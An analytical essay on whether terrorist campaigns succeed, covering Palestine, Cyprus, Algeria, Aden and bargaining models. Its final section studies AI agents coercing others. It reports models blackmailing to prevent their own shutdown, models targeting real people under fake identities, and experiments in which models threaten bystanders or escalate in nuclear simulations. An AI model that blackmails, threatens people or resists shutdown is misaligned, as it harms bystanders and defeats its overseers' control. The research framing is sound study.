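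Britain did not give the attackers what they wanted, either, since it announced that it would leave without endorsing a Jewish state. In a telegram on September 27, 1947, the United Kingdom Delegation to the United Nations (1947) reported that Jewish representatives at first suspected a trick to prolong British rule and were then disappointed that Britain had not approved partition. The United Nations voted for partition in November. The Irgun rejected it, the Haganah did most of the fighting in the war that followed, and Begin did not become prime minister until 1977.

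Lehi's assassination of Lord Moyne in November 1944 may have delayed the creation of a Jewish state. Moyne was the British minister responsible for the Middle East and a close friend of Winston Churchill. Hoffman writes that Churchill then abandoned his plan to partition Palestine. Churchill lost office the next July, so the plan might have failed anyway.

### Cyprus

Few governments have reversed their position as completely, and as soon after a terrorist campaign began, as Britain did over Cyprus. In July 1954 Henry Hopkinson, a British minister answering questions about Cyprus, told the Commons that some territories could never expect to be fully independent. EOKA, a Greek Cypriot organisation led by the former Greek army officer Georgios Grivas, began its attacks in April 1955, and Cyprus became independent in August 1960.

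But EOKA had fought for union with Greece. It killed roughly 100 British soldiers and about 200 Greek Cypriot civilians, many of whom it accused of informing or of opposing it. Killing those civilians frightened other Greek Cypriots into silence and probably put little direct pressure on London.

British priorities also changed during the campaign. After the failed invasion of Egypt in 1956, British planners came to think that they needed bases on Cyprus but not the whole island. The attacks contributed to this change by tying down many thousands of troops and making the rest of the island expensive to govern. But once Britain could keep the bases, it had much less to lose from independence than it would have had in 1954.

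Turkey was then the main obstacle to union. Turkish Cypriots, who made up about 18 percent of the population, feared Greek rule, and some formed their own armed group, which demanded partition. In 1958 Greek and Turkish Cypriots began killing each other. In September of that year Archbishop Makarios, the political leader of the Greek Cypriots, let it be known that he would accept independence instead of union. Greece and Turkey agreed on the terms in Zurich in February 1959, and Britain accepted them in London a week later.

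The settlement prohibited both union and partition, left Britain with two sovereign bases covering 99 square miles, and gave Turkey a right to intervene. Makarios became president, and Grivas went to Greece. In 1974 supporters of union overthrew Makarios with the help of the Greek military government. Turkey invaded, and the island has been divided ever since. Hoffman counts Cyprus as a success because it became independent. But the campaign failed to achieve EOKA's own aim of union with Greece, and it may have made union harder by alarming Turkey.

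### Algeria

France regarded Algeria as part of its territory, and about a million Europeans lived there, so France had far more to lose by withdrawing than Britain had in Palestine. The National Liberation Front, or FLN, began its war for independence on November 1, 1954. According to Connelly's *A Diplomatic Revolution* (2002), the FLN's future leaders had concluded years earlier that they could not defeat France by force and would have to use international opinion to put pressure on the French government.

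On August 20, 1955, about 200 FLN fighters led local people in attacks around the port of Philippeville. They killed 123 men, women and children, 52 of them Muslims. French soldiers and settlers then killed 1,273 Muslims by the official count, but a French official privately told an American diplomat that more than 20,000 had died. Two of the FLN's planners later said they had meant to relieve pressure on other regions and force the uncommitted to choose sides. Within six weeks, 61 Muslim deputies in the Algerian Assembly, including politicians whom France had hoped to win over with reforms, had signed a declaration that most of the population supported "the Algerian national idea". Provocation is supposed to turn moderates against the government in this way. Many Muslims also fled to the mountains and joined the rebels, and by the end of the year the FLN had about 6,000 regular fighters.

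The FLN turned to Algiers because people abroad would notice attacks there. One of its leaders, Ramdane Abbane, asked his followers whether it was better to kill ten enemies in a riverbed, where nobody would write about it, or one in Algiers, where the American press would report it the next day. After France began guillotining captured rebels in June 1956, the FLN assassinated European men in the city. Settlers, with police connivance, blew up a suspect's house and three others, and the FLN then began bombing civilians indiscriminately. It called a general strike for January 28, 1957, to coincide with a United Nations debate on Algeria.

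Paratroopers relied on torture and broke the strike within days and the FLN's network in Algiers within months. French forces sent 24,000 Muslims from the city to internment centres in eight months, and the secretary general of the police, Paul Teitgen, found that almost 4,000 people had disappeared. The United Nations passed only a vague resolution calling for a just solution. The FLN's leaders fled abroad, where a colleague called the whole operation "stupid and ridiculous".

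By 1961 fewer than 15,000 FLN fighters remained in Algeria, in bands of ten or twenty, against half a million French troops. France had also sealed the borders, which kept thousands of better-armed Algerian soldiers in Tunisia and Morocco and out of the war. Yet France conceded more as the FLN grew weaker. Connelly calls this a paradox and attributes it to how the war affected France outside Algeria.

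France lost support because of the methods it used to win the Battle of Algiers. In 1957 a French diplomat complained that France's position at the United Nations was getting worse while its position in Algeria improved. In 1958 *La Question*, Henri Alleg's memoir of his torture by French soldiers, sold 60,000 copies in a few weeks before the government banned it, and then became a bestseller abroad. French censorship also made foreign journalists sceptical of true stories about FLN atrocities, such as the massacre of the men of Melouza, a village that supported a rival group.

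The war also made France dependent on its creditors. In 1956 France spent $850 million of its reserves and foreign credits, and the United States was reluctant to lend more while the fighting continued. Early in 1957 the head of the French Treasury told an American diplomat that the finance minister would propose bringing 100,000 men home from Algeria. He wanted the cuts announced before the prime minister visited Washington, so that nobody would attribute them to American pressure.

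French attempts to isolate the FLN worsened France's position. In February 1958 French aircraft bombed a Tunisian border village. The United States pressed France to accept a political settlement, and the National Assembly brought down the government in protest. A settlers' uprising in Algiers that May returned Charles de Gaulle to power.

On September 16, 1959, as a new session of the United Nations General Assembly opened, de Gaulle offered the Algerians a vote on their future, with independence as one option. Weeks earlier, his information minister had told the cabinet that it had to choose between its Algerian policy and its international policy. Connelly infers that de Gaulle acted partly to win the vote at the United Nations. The timing and de Gaulle's own remarks support this, though his biographer Jean Lacouture insisted that de Gaulle would never have made such a decision to please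 the Americans. De Gaulle also had a reason unrelated to diplomacy, asking how France could absorb ten million Muslims who would soon be twenty million and then forty.

All that time the FLN only had to survive. Its government in exile was quarrelling and had no way through the border defences. Its president urged his colleagues to hold on for another year or two, hoping that France would give up. The final agreement, signed at Evian on March 18, 1962, gave Algeria independence and the Sahara with its oil. France kept a naval base for 15 years and its Saharan test sites for five, and obtained elaborate guarantees for the European settlers.

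Those guarantees gave the settlers little protection. In 1958 an Algerian official, Mabrouk Belhocine, had proposed making the settlers tempting promises, because nobody could stop the FLN from revising them once the French army had gone. France conceded anyway. It could protect the population of mainland France by leaving, so the settlers bore most of the risk that the promises would be broken.

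The FLN won a war in which killing civilians was only one part of its campaign. Most of the civilians it killed were Muslims, and it killed them mainly to control the population it claimed to represent. The French army attributed 66,000 civilian deaths to the FLN and none to itself, so the figure is suspect, but only 3,663 European civilians were dead or missing by the ceasefire. The bombings that most influenced Paris killed comparatively few people, and their effect came largely from the French response.

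A second terrorist campaign in the Algerian war makes it harder to credit the FLN's bombs with winning independence. From 1961 the Secret Army Organisation (OAS), a group of settlers and renegade officers, tried to keep Algeria French by killing Muslims, police and officials. Its attacks around Algiers in the war's final half-year caused three times as many casualties as the FLN's had caused there in the previous six years. The OAS gained nothing, as de Gaulle continued the negotiations and about 800,000 Europeans left Algeria within a year of independence, many because of the violence the OAS had started.

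### Aden

Aden, at the southern tip of Arabia, was Britain's main military base in the Middle East. The National Liberation Front (NLF) wanted to remove Britain and its base and overthrow the local rulers Britain supported. Its revolt began in the mountains to the north in October 1963. In July 1964, when there had been few attacks in the town itself, Britain promised independence by 1968 but intended to keep the base.

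In February 1966 a new government announced that it would give up the base as well. British counts put the number of violent incidents in Aden at roughly 290 in 1965, 500 in 1966 and nearly 3,000 in the first ten months of 1967. About nine tenths of the recorded incidents therefore came after the announcement and cannot have caused it. The worst day for British troops was June 20, 1967, when more than 20 soldiers died after local security forces mutinied.

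The government gave cost as its reason, since its defence review set out to cut military spending and Aden was expensive. The earlier attacks may still have contributed. In September 1965 gunmen murdered the British speaker of Aden's legislature, and Britain suspended the constitution later that month. Dalton's point about wasps' nests also applied to Aden, since a base in a hostile town needs many of its soldiers just to guard it.

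The announcement probably made the violence worse. Local rulers who had relied on British protection now knew that it would end, and people who had worked with the British had good reason to change sides. The NLF and its Egyptian-backed rival, the Front for the Liberation of Occupied South Yemen, fought each other for control. By November 1967 the NLF had won, with the local army on its side. Britain negotiated the handover with the NLF in Geneva and left on November 30, about six weeks before the date it had set that summer.

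The NLF got almost everything it wanted, which doesn't fit Rapoport's claim that every anticolonial group fell short of its goals. But it defeated its Arab rivals by force, and the British decision that made this possible came before most of its attacks.

### Colonies that left without a campaign

OER Project's *Connecting Decolonization and the Cold War* counts seventeen colonies that became independent from Britain, France and Belgium in 1960 alone. Most of them had no armed campaign, so something other than terrorism was ending colonial rule across most of the world. For each of these four cases, we therefore need to ask whether violence brought about independence, changed its date, or affected who governed afterwards.

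Malta is a good comparison for Cyprus because both were Mediterranean islands that Britain valued as fortresses. Malta became independent in 1964 without an armed campaign. If Cyprus would otherwise have followed the same course, EOKA's campaign brought independence forward by about four years. The comparison is imperfect because Malta had no Turkish minority and no neighbouring state that wanted to annex it.

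Violence in Aden had little effect on the date of independence, since Britain had promised independence by 1968 before the urban campaign really began, but it did change who ruled afterwards. In South Yemen, the NLF removed the ruling families Britain had protected and built a Marxist state. Their counterparts in Bahrain, Qatar and the sheikhdoms that became the United Arab Emirates stayed in power when Britain left in 1971.

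Britain held Palestine under a mandate and was supposed to prepare it for eventual independence. Neighbouring Transjordan, also a British mandate, became independent in 1946 without fighting Britain. The Irgun and Lehi probably hastened the British departure by months or a few years, though nobody can say exactly how long. The Haganah's victory in the war of 1948 and the strength of the Labour Zionists, not the Irgun and Lehi, determined who governed.

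Algeria is the case where violence most plausibly decided whether independence came in that generation. Settlers there had blocked or weakened reforms for decades, so a peaceful movement had little prospect of winning soon. The OER Project notes that decolonisation was slower where Europeans had settled. Kenya, Angola, Mozambique and Rhodesia also had influential settler populations, and all had armed revolts before independence. The war in Algeria also shaped who ruled afterwards. In the summer of 1962, the army that had waited outside the country's borders marched in and installed Ahmed Ben Bella, pushing aside many of the men who had negotiated at Evian.

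Comparing independence dates may understate what violence achieved, because events in the violent colonies affected the peaceful ones. Connelly argues that France conceded independence to Morocco and Tunisia in 1956 largely to isolate Algeria, and that the Algerian war sped up decolonisation south of the Sahara. Some colonies may therefore have gained independence early and peacefully because the French did not want another Algeria. On this account, France conceded in some places to save its strength for Algeria, whereas the fear of encouraging other challengers gives a government reason to refuse concessions.

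The four campaigns inspired many later ones. Hoffman reports that the later IRA, the Tamil Tigers and the African National Congress all cited the Algerian example, and that American forces found a copy of Begin's memoir in an al-Qaida training camp in Afghanistan. But Rapoport observes that separatists in Spain, Turkey and France made little progress, because those countries did not see themselves as colonial powers and were not ambivalent about staying. The Tamil Tigers faced the same difficulty, since the Sri Lankan government was fighting in its own country and could not end the war by sending its army home.

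## Whose goals count when success is judged

EOKA's campaign in Cyprus looks like a success if the goal was independence and a failure if it was union with Greece. Nobody disputes what happened on the island. The disagreement is about which goals to compare it with, and whose. Researchers have used four standards:

- **Stated demands:** whether the government granted what the group publicly asked for.
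- **Any policy change:** whether the government moved in the group's direction at all.
- **The organisation's own ends:** whether the group survived, attracted recruits, money and attention, or came to lead its movement.
- **Supporters' gains:** whether the people who fund, shelter or otherwise back the group got a policy they preferred.

Abrahms mainly uses the first and Pape the second. Thomas uses a looser version of the second, since she counts an invitation to talks.

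The political scientist Peter Krause argues in *Cuando el terrorismo es eficaz* (2016), which restates his 2013 framework, that Pape and Abrahms agree about what happened in every case they both studied. Pape judges success against the situation before the campaign, and Abrahms against the group's ultimate goal.

Pape counts concessions after six of 11 suicide campaigns, but only one, Hezbollah's against the United States and France, ended with the demand met in full. That is a success rate of 9 percent, close to the 7 percent that Abrahms found, or 18 percent if Israel's partial withdrawal from Lebanon also counts. Counting Abrahms's limited successes closes less of the gap between the two studies, because it raises his rate only to 17 percent. Krause attributes part of the remaining difference to small groups on Abrahms's list, such as the Real IRA, which fail more often.

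### Six outcomes under four standards

The table applies all four standards to six outcomes. The last column counts only policy, leaving aside what the campaign cost the supporters.

| Outcome | Stated demands | Any policy change | Organisation's ends | Supporters' gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hamas, April 1994 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Al-Qaida, September 11 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Provisional IRA, 1998 agreement | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
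| Tamil Tigers, to 2009 | No | Yes | No | No |
| FLN in Algeria, to 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OAS in Algeria, to 1962 | No | No | No | No |
| **Success rate** | **17%** | **83%** | **50%** | **50%** |

These six cases can't show how often terrorism works, because they are too few and were deliberately chosen to differ. A "yes" also doesn't mean that the attacks caused the outcome. But the success rate ranges from 17 to 83 percent depending on the standard, with no disagreement about the facts. Only the FLN's victory and the OAS's defeat get the same verdict under every standard.

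Hamas demanded that Israel leave all of Palestine, but Israel left only part of Gaza. Most Palestinians welcomed the withdrawal, and 65 percent had approved of the plan in a September 1993 poll cited by Coe and colleagues. Hamas gained little, because the territory passed to its rival, the Palestine Liberation Organization, and most Palestinians then disapproved of suicide bombings.

Krause calls the September 11 attacks a moderate success for al-Qaida as an organisation, because they moved it to the centre of the jihadist movement. But the Taliban, who had sheltered al-Qaida, lost power within months.

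Some of the codes are debatable. American troops left Saudi Arabia, but the United States had greatly increased its forces in the region, so policy as a whole moved against al-Qaida. It also matters when success is judged. Krause counts the Tamil Tigers as an organisational success because they dominated the Tamil movement until 2009. Someone coding the table in 2005 would also have counted them as a success and put the organisational column at 67 percent.

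### Whether to take demands at face value

In *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Abrahms defends measuring success by how far terrorism advances a group's political platform. The main advantage of this standard is that the group announces its platform before anyone knows the outcome, so neither the group nor a sympathetic researcher can easily adopt a weaker definition of success later. It also compares small gains with the group's full demands, so Israel's withdrawals in the 1990s look less impressive beside a demand for the whole country.

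The main objection is that people who bargain ask for more than they expect to get. In the earlier example of a disputed territory, both sides preferred a settlement to a fight if it gave the group between 25 and 40 percent. A group that demanded everything and settled for 38 percent would count as a failure, even though it got nearly the best deal available and more land than a "successful" group that demanded and received 30 percent. Pape therefore prefers the looser standard, arguing that terrorists' aims "are often more mainstream than observers realize".

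If demands were only opening bids, groups should accept good compromises. Abrahms (2008), in *What Terrorists Really Want*, argues that terrorist groups reflexively reject such offers. The Irgun's rejection of partition and Hamas's opposition to the Oslo Accords fit his view. But Sinn Féin accepted an agreement that left Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom, so some groups will settle for much less than they demand. Ideally, success would be measured against the least a group would have accepted, but outsiders rarely know what that was. Stated platforms are also harder to use as a standard because, according to Abrahms, groups keep changing them.

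### What the organisation gains

Krause thinks researchers who look only at stated demands miss what armed groups want most. The Heights, a Boston College newspaper, reported that in a debate with Abrahms and Pape, Krause compared the groups to politicians, who promise better health care but above all want to get elected.

The Provisional IRA is his clearest example. It split from the IRA as a minority faction in 1969, and by the mid-1970s it had eclipsed the organisation it left. In 2001 its political wing, Sinn Féin, overtook the nonviolent Social Democratic and Labour Party as the largest nationalist party in Northern Ireland. But violence can also ruin an organisation. The Quebec Liberation Front lost support after it murdered a provincial minister in 1970.

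How much this standard changes the overall success rate depends on what counts as an organisational gain. *The effectiveness of terrorism* reports that in three large studies only 7 to 13 percent of groups achieved some or all of their objectives, while 43 percent of groups ended by joining the political process. Counting both outcomes as success would raise the rate to at least 50 percent. But although politics gave Sinn Féin a route to power, a group that has run out of money and recruits may join only because it is a respectable way to stop fighting.

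Abrahms doubts that terrorism helps organisations much. In a 2013 reply to Krause published by H-Diplo/ISSF, he asks why groups that use it have so few members if it attracts supporters. He argues that the danger deters recruits and that indiscriminate killing alienates sympathisers. His comparison has the same weakness as many others here, because groups may be small for reasons unrelated to their tactics. But it means Krause has to show that groups grew because of their attacks. Fortna found that wars involving terrorism tend to last longer, which is some evidence that it helps groups survive, though wars can also last longer because neither side can win.

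Violence can help an organisation while hurting its cause. In *The political effectiveness of non-state violence*, Krause (2011) compared 29 groups in the Palestinian, Irish, Zionist and Algerian national movements. Violence achieved more politically when one group dominated a movement than when several competed. Weaker groups were more likely to pursue only their own position, at the movement's expense. A bombing that wrecks a negotiation may therefore serve the bombers' goals but harm the people they claim to represent.

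### Comradeship as the goal

In a 2008 article, Abrahms questions whether members of terrorist groups care much about politics. He argues that terrorists are rational but use terrorism mainly to develop "strong affective ties with fellow terrorists". By that standard, a campaign that never changes a government's policy could still give its members what they joined for.

He bases this on behaviour that is hard to explain if terrorist groups put political results first. They often leave attacks unclaimed, so the government does not know whom to appease. They fight rivals that have the same platform, and they carry on after the original grievance is gone. Schneier writes in *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists*, a summary of the article, that recruits usually have friends or relatives in the group, often have no previous involvement in its cause, and often can't describe its goals.

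*What Makes Terrorists Tick* (Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues, 2009) replies that the same behaviour can be strategic, given the relationship between leaders and their constituents. A group trying to outbid its rivals for support, for instance, has good reason to attack the one most like itself, because both want the same supporters. Any secret organisation also has reason to recruit through friends, because it needs people it can trust.

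Knowing why people join also does little to explain why leaders order attacks. Many soldiers enlist for pay and comradeship, but that doesn't explain why their government goes to war. Abrahms infers a motive from an effect when he treats political failure as evidence that members want something other than politics, and he thinks this same inference misleads governments about terrorists. Solidarity probably explains why some groups persist despite failing, but it is a poor measure of whether their violence coerces anyone.

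### How moderate supporters can use an extreme group

Coe and colleagues accept that groups rarely get what they demand, but argue that the groups' supporters sometimes do. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published their model in 2025, but the details here come from the February 2024 version.

The model has three actors: a government, a base of supporters and a violent group. Suppose policy runs from 0, which the government prefers, to 100, which the group wants, and the supporters want 30. Each actor loses one point in every round for each point by which policy differs from its ideal. A round has three steps:

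1. The government sets a policy.
2. The supporters decide how much to give the group.
3. The group decides whether to attack.

An attack hurts all three. It also has a small chance of bringing the group to power, after which policy stays at 100 for good. Otherwise, the government's policy stands for that round and the sequence starts again.

These supporters would never keep funding the group until it won, because a policy of 100 is 70 points from their ideal, while no concession is only 30 points from it. But they can threaten to fund it for one round whenever the government offers less than 30. Three conditions must then hold.

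First, the attack has to cost the government enough. Suppose each round matters 90 percent as much as the one before it, and a supported attack has a 1 percent chance of bringing the group to power. Withholding the concession saves the government 30 for one round, after which the concession resumes. If the group won, the government would lose a further 70 in every round, worth 700 in total. The government therefore concedes if

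cost of the attack + 0.01 × 700 ≥ 0.99 × 30

which means the attack must cost it at least 22.7.

Second, the supporters must be willing to carry out the threat. Restoring the concession from the next round on is worth 270 to them, and the risk that the group wins reduces their expected gain only slightly, so they will accept losses of up to about 263, counting their contributions and the government's reprisals.

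Third, the group must gain more from attacking than it loses, counting the money and status it receives, its small chance of winning and the restored concession. Extremism helps because a group that wants more radical change will fight in return for less support, and because the government fears its victory more. Coe and colleagues compare this with nuclear brinkmanship, in which one side raises the risk of a disaster that neither wants.

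The threat fails if the government can easily absorb attacks or severely punish supporters. Even when the threat could work, it fails if nobody expects a concession, because supporters then have no reason to pay for an attack and the government has no reason to concede. The model therefore explains how supporters could gain, but it does not establish that they usually will.

### Evidence from Hamas and the Provisional IRA

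Coe and colleagues test the model with polls. In October 2003, during the second intifada, 76 percent of Palestinians preferred two states or a single state agreed with Israel, and only 21 percent wanted Palestinian rule over both peoples. Israel's concessions were much closer to what the majority wanted than to what Hamas wanted. The model predicts that such concessions will reduce support for violence, and then violence itself.

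| Average for the period | Peace process, 1993–2000 | Second intifada, 2000–January 2005 | Gaza withdrawal, February–December 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for negotiations | 70% | 50% | 78% |
| Support for attacks on Israeli civilians | 29% | 53% | 41% |
| Israeli deaths a year | 43 | 190 | 51 |

Many Palestinians' reasoning also fit the model. In September 2005, 57 percent named attacks as the most important reason for Israel's decision to leave Gaza. During that year, 60 to 70 percent opposed further attacks from Gaza if the withdrawal was complete. Their belief that violence had worked doesn't prove that it had, but it explains why they might support violence and then want it to stop.

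The timing is less convincing, because Israeli deaths peaked in 2002 and were falling well before parliament approved the withdrawal in February 2005. During that decline, Israel was building its barrier and arresting militants across the West Bank. Although support for attacks had fallen, the concession had not weakened Hamas, which won the Palestinian election in January 2006, just after the period in the table ends.

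In Northern Ireland, only 46 percent of Catholics considered British withdrawal an essential part of a peace deal, while 78 percent said the same of a bill of rights and 70 percent of police reform. The Good Friday Agreement addressed every change that a majority of Catholics considered essential, but it did not include British withdrawal, the IRA's main demand. Republican groups killed about 60 people a year from the late 1970s to 1993, and fewer than ten a year from 1999.

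Again, much of the fall in violence came before the political settlement. The IRA declared its ceasefire in 1994, four years before the Good Friday Agreement. Its members may have expected concessions, but the timing is also consistent with their having concluded that they could not win.

A more basic problem is that the polls cover all Palestinians and all Northern Irish Catholics, not just those who backed the violence. Before 2001, most Northern Irish nationalists voted for a party that opposed the violence. The moderate majority in the polls may therefore be poor evidence of what the people who hid weapons or gave money wanted.

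### Whether the supporters came out ahead

Coe and colleagues acknowledge that a concession may be worth less than the campaign cost the supporters. Their model understates this danger, because one round of attacks is enough to restore the concession. Suppose instead that the government holds out for longer, that each round costs the supporters 100, and that the group has no real chance of winning. Valued from the start of the campaign, the totals are:

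| Rounds before the government concedes | Cost to supporters | Value of the concession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 270 |
| 2 | 190 | 243 |
| 3 | 271 | 219 |

By the third round the supporters have lost more than they gained, and they may regret the campaign even if they behaved rationally throughout. At the start of every round, accepting a loss of 100 for a concession worth 270 looks sensible if they expect the government to give in next.

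Northern Ireland may be such a case. In December 1973 the British and Irish governments and several local parties agreed at Sunningdale that Catholics and Protestants would share power. The IRA opposed the arrangement, and a strike by Protestant workers brought it down in May 1974. More than 2,000 people died in the conflict between then and 1998. The 1998 agreement went further, including on policing and prisoners, but Catholics had come close to getting part of it 24 years earlier. The second intifada killed more than 3,000 Palestinians before Israel left Gaza. Two years later, Hamas seized the territory and Israel blockaded it.

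### Choosing the goal afterwards

With four standards available, almost any campaign can look like a success. Five of the six outcomes in the first table succeed by at least one standard, and five of the six fail by at least one. Suppose violence achieved nothing and campaigns met each standard by luck one time in five. If the standards were independent, the chance of meeting at least one would be

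1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 percent

The standards overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 20 percent. Abrahms makes the same point in his reply to Krause, writing that terrorism succeeds 100 percent of the time if the goal is to harm civilians and instil fear.

Krause tries to prevent this by counting only effects that the attackers intended. The September 11 attacks, for example, helped weaken the Tamil Tigers by reducing their funding, but he doesn't count that for or against al-Qaida. The rule is sensible, though hard to apply when leaders describe their intentions only after seeing the results, as bin Laden did in 2004.

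Coe and colleagues limit the problem by measuring what supporters wanted and predicting how support should change after a concession. If support for violence had stayed high, that would have counted against their prediction. They still had to decide who the supporters were, and they chose the Palestinian public and Arab states because most experts regard Hamas as a mainly Palestinian organisation. But Iran also gave Hamas money, training and weapons, and a partial Israeli withdrawal was much further from what Iran wanted than from what these supporters wanted.

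## Whether the same failures would hold for AI agents that threaten bystanders

In every campaign described so far, people made the threats and people decided how to answer them. These campaigns could therefore have failed as much because of human psychology as because of the structure of the bargain. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email and web browsers. If a human group told one to threaten people outside a dispute in order to influence a government, a company or another AI system, most of the earlier findings would apply directly. Those findings are a less certain guide to an agent that made such threats for goals of its own.

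There seems to be no well-documented case of such a threat as of early December 2026. That is only weak evidence that none has happened, because there may be no systematic record. In November, Matias (2026) asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment and intimidation by AI agents.

Some incidents resemble AI agents threatening bystanders to coerce someone else, but they lack either a demand or a bystander. *AI Agents Use Fake Identities In Security Test, Target Real People* (PowerTalk 96.7, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI used fake identities to target real people during British security tests. Targeting outsiders is coercion only if it comes with a demand. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 experiments in which models in fictional companies resorted to blackmail to prevent their own shutdown. Ordinary blackmail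 includes a demand, but it threatens the person who can comply rather than a bystander.

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) proposed a research agenda on conflict between powerful AI systems. It treats extortion as a failure of cooperation, since carrying out a threat hurts the target and usually the attacker too. Clifton suggests studying hostage-taking and ransomware, including the damage to third parties, but warns that we may learn little about AI systems from such cases. That warning also applies here, because most of what follows about AI attackers is inferred from human groups.

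| Why campaigns fail | What the failure depends on | What could change with AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread aims | Partly human targets | Aims could be harder to judge, or open to inspection |
| Weak assurance | Structure of bargaining | Promises could become verifiable |
| Too little harm for the stakes | Structure of bargaining | Attackers could do more harm, but AI targets may not value the victims |
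| Anger and a harder line | Mostly human targets | AI targets have no voters, but may still escalate |
| Fear of encouraging others | Structure of bargaining | Many more attackers could learn from one concession |
| Wanting survival or status | Human attackers | An agent needs no recruits, but may want to keep running |

### What an AI agent could prove about itself

People who see attackers kill civilians tend to infer that the attackers want to destroy their society. A human government would probably draw the same inference about an AI agent, and it might start out more suspicious. In the earlier example, the government thought that 10 percent of groups were implacable before an attack on civilians and 20 percent after one. If it started at 30 percent for AI agents, the same attack would raise its estimate to

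(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 0.49

If conceding brings harm of 100, the government would then concede only if it expected refusing to bring at least 196, compared with 125 when its estimate is 20 percent. The starting figure is invented, but there are reasons to expect suspicion. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that information failures are especially likely between AI and humans because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret.

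On the other hand, an AI agent might be able to show its target how it makes decisions. Clifton describes a model by Moshe Tennenholtz in which players submit programs that can read each other's code before a one-off prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, they both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting something else because that would lose the other's cooperation.

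An attacker might use the same ability to prove that it would stop once the target complied, which human groups can rarely do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and co-authors, gives the example of ransomware, which would work better if hackers could commit to restoring a victim's data after payment. The threat could also become more credible. Hammond and co-authors suggest that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if attackers could tie credible threats to complicated demands. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises a milder concern, that assistants better at committing themselves may get their way at other people's expense.

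But reading a program is useful only if that program controls the attacker. Clifton imagines two robots that play the game by pressing buttons, and a robot may press a different button from the one its disclosed code selects. A promise by one agent also doesn't bind its operator or other copies of it. Goldstein expects commitment problems to be especially common in conflicts between AI and humans. Better assurance is possible, but we shouldn't assume that AI attackers would have it.

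### Harm that the target may not feel

An AI agent might be able to threaten more people than a small human group could, which would help where human groups fail for lack of destructive power. But a threat to bystanders influences a target only to the extent that the target cares about them. In the first worked example, the government faced harm of 150 if it refused and a loss of 120 if it conceded. A company or an AI system that gave the victims' losses half their weight would count the harm as 75 and refuse. The threat works only if the target gives those losses more than 80 percent of their weight.

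Smith and colleagues tested how AI targets respond to threats, including threats against a third person. Six language models each tried to get one of three other models to approve a request that the target had good reason to reject. In the comparison runs, the requesting model only presented the request. In the coercion runs, the researchers told it to use threats and gave it the means to damage the target's standing or to put a named, fictional person at risk of financial and reputational harm.

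Targets approved about 8 percent of requests in the comparison runs and 14 percent in the coercion runs, with 10,800 runs of each kind. The 5.7-percentage-point difference was less than a third of the effect of telling the agent to persuade. It probably overstates what threats achieved, because coercing agents could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. By the target's first reply, the gap was only 0.7 points.

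Models that threatened more often did not win approval more often. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never threatened and won approval in 18 percent of its coercion runs, the same as Kimi K2.6, which threatened in 98 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in every coercion run and won approval in 13 and 12 percent, respectively. The models also differ in how well they argue, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a threat.

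Targets that refused after a threat called it coercion in 80 percent of cases and said in 77 percent that it had no bearing on their decision, even when refusing put the named person at risk. No target that approved gave the threat as its reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments made alongside the threat may have persuaded these targets, or may have let them back down without admitting it.

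A government might be easier to coerce than the AI targets, which were reviewers with documents to check and may have suspected that the victim was not real. The results also don't separate threats against the named person from threats against the target itself. Ignoring a threat protects the target's decision, but it makes the bystander safer only if attackers know in advance that the threat will fail.

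Threats had larger effects when two AI assistants had to agree on a meeting time. Each wanted a slot that was costly for the other, and one slot was acceptable to both. An assistant scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one and 0 for a costly slot or no meeting. Coercing assistants got their preferred slot in 53.5 percent of runs, compared with 2.7 percent in the comparison runs, but 44.7 percent of their negotiations ended without a meeting. Averaging the published results for each target shows how much the outcome depended on the other side:

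| Target | Change in the coercing assistant's score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +0.19 |
| Gemma 4 | +0.30 |

The average gain across all three targets was only about 0.04, so an attacker that could not tell which target it faced would have gained almost nothing by threatening. Some of the breakdowns come from the experiment's design, because the coercing assistants were forbidden to compromise and had fewer messages. The test is also more about refusal than about bystanders, since the threats included such things as a bad review of the collaboration.

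Older models were less consistent. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person or business, mostly for models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas unless the target ends an advertising campaign. The researchers had to rewrite their instructions to get more varied and sensible behaviour, so the final experiments don't show how often such models would concede without that guidance.

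### Whether AI targets also take a harder line

Attacks on civilians can turn voters against a concession. This effect depends on how the people under attack react, so it would still happen if an AI agent attacked a democracy's citizens. Voters might be angrier at a machine than at a human group, or they might blame its operator, and past attacks by human groups provide little evidence about which is more likely.

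An AI target may still answer pressure with escalation, even though it has no voters to please. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose an action, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up, and after 18 percent of those that reached tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The most accommodating action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of all actions.

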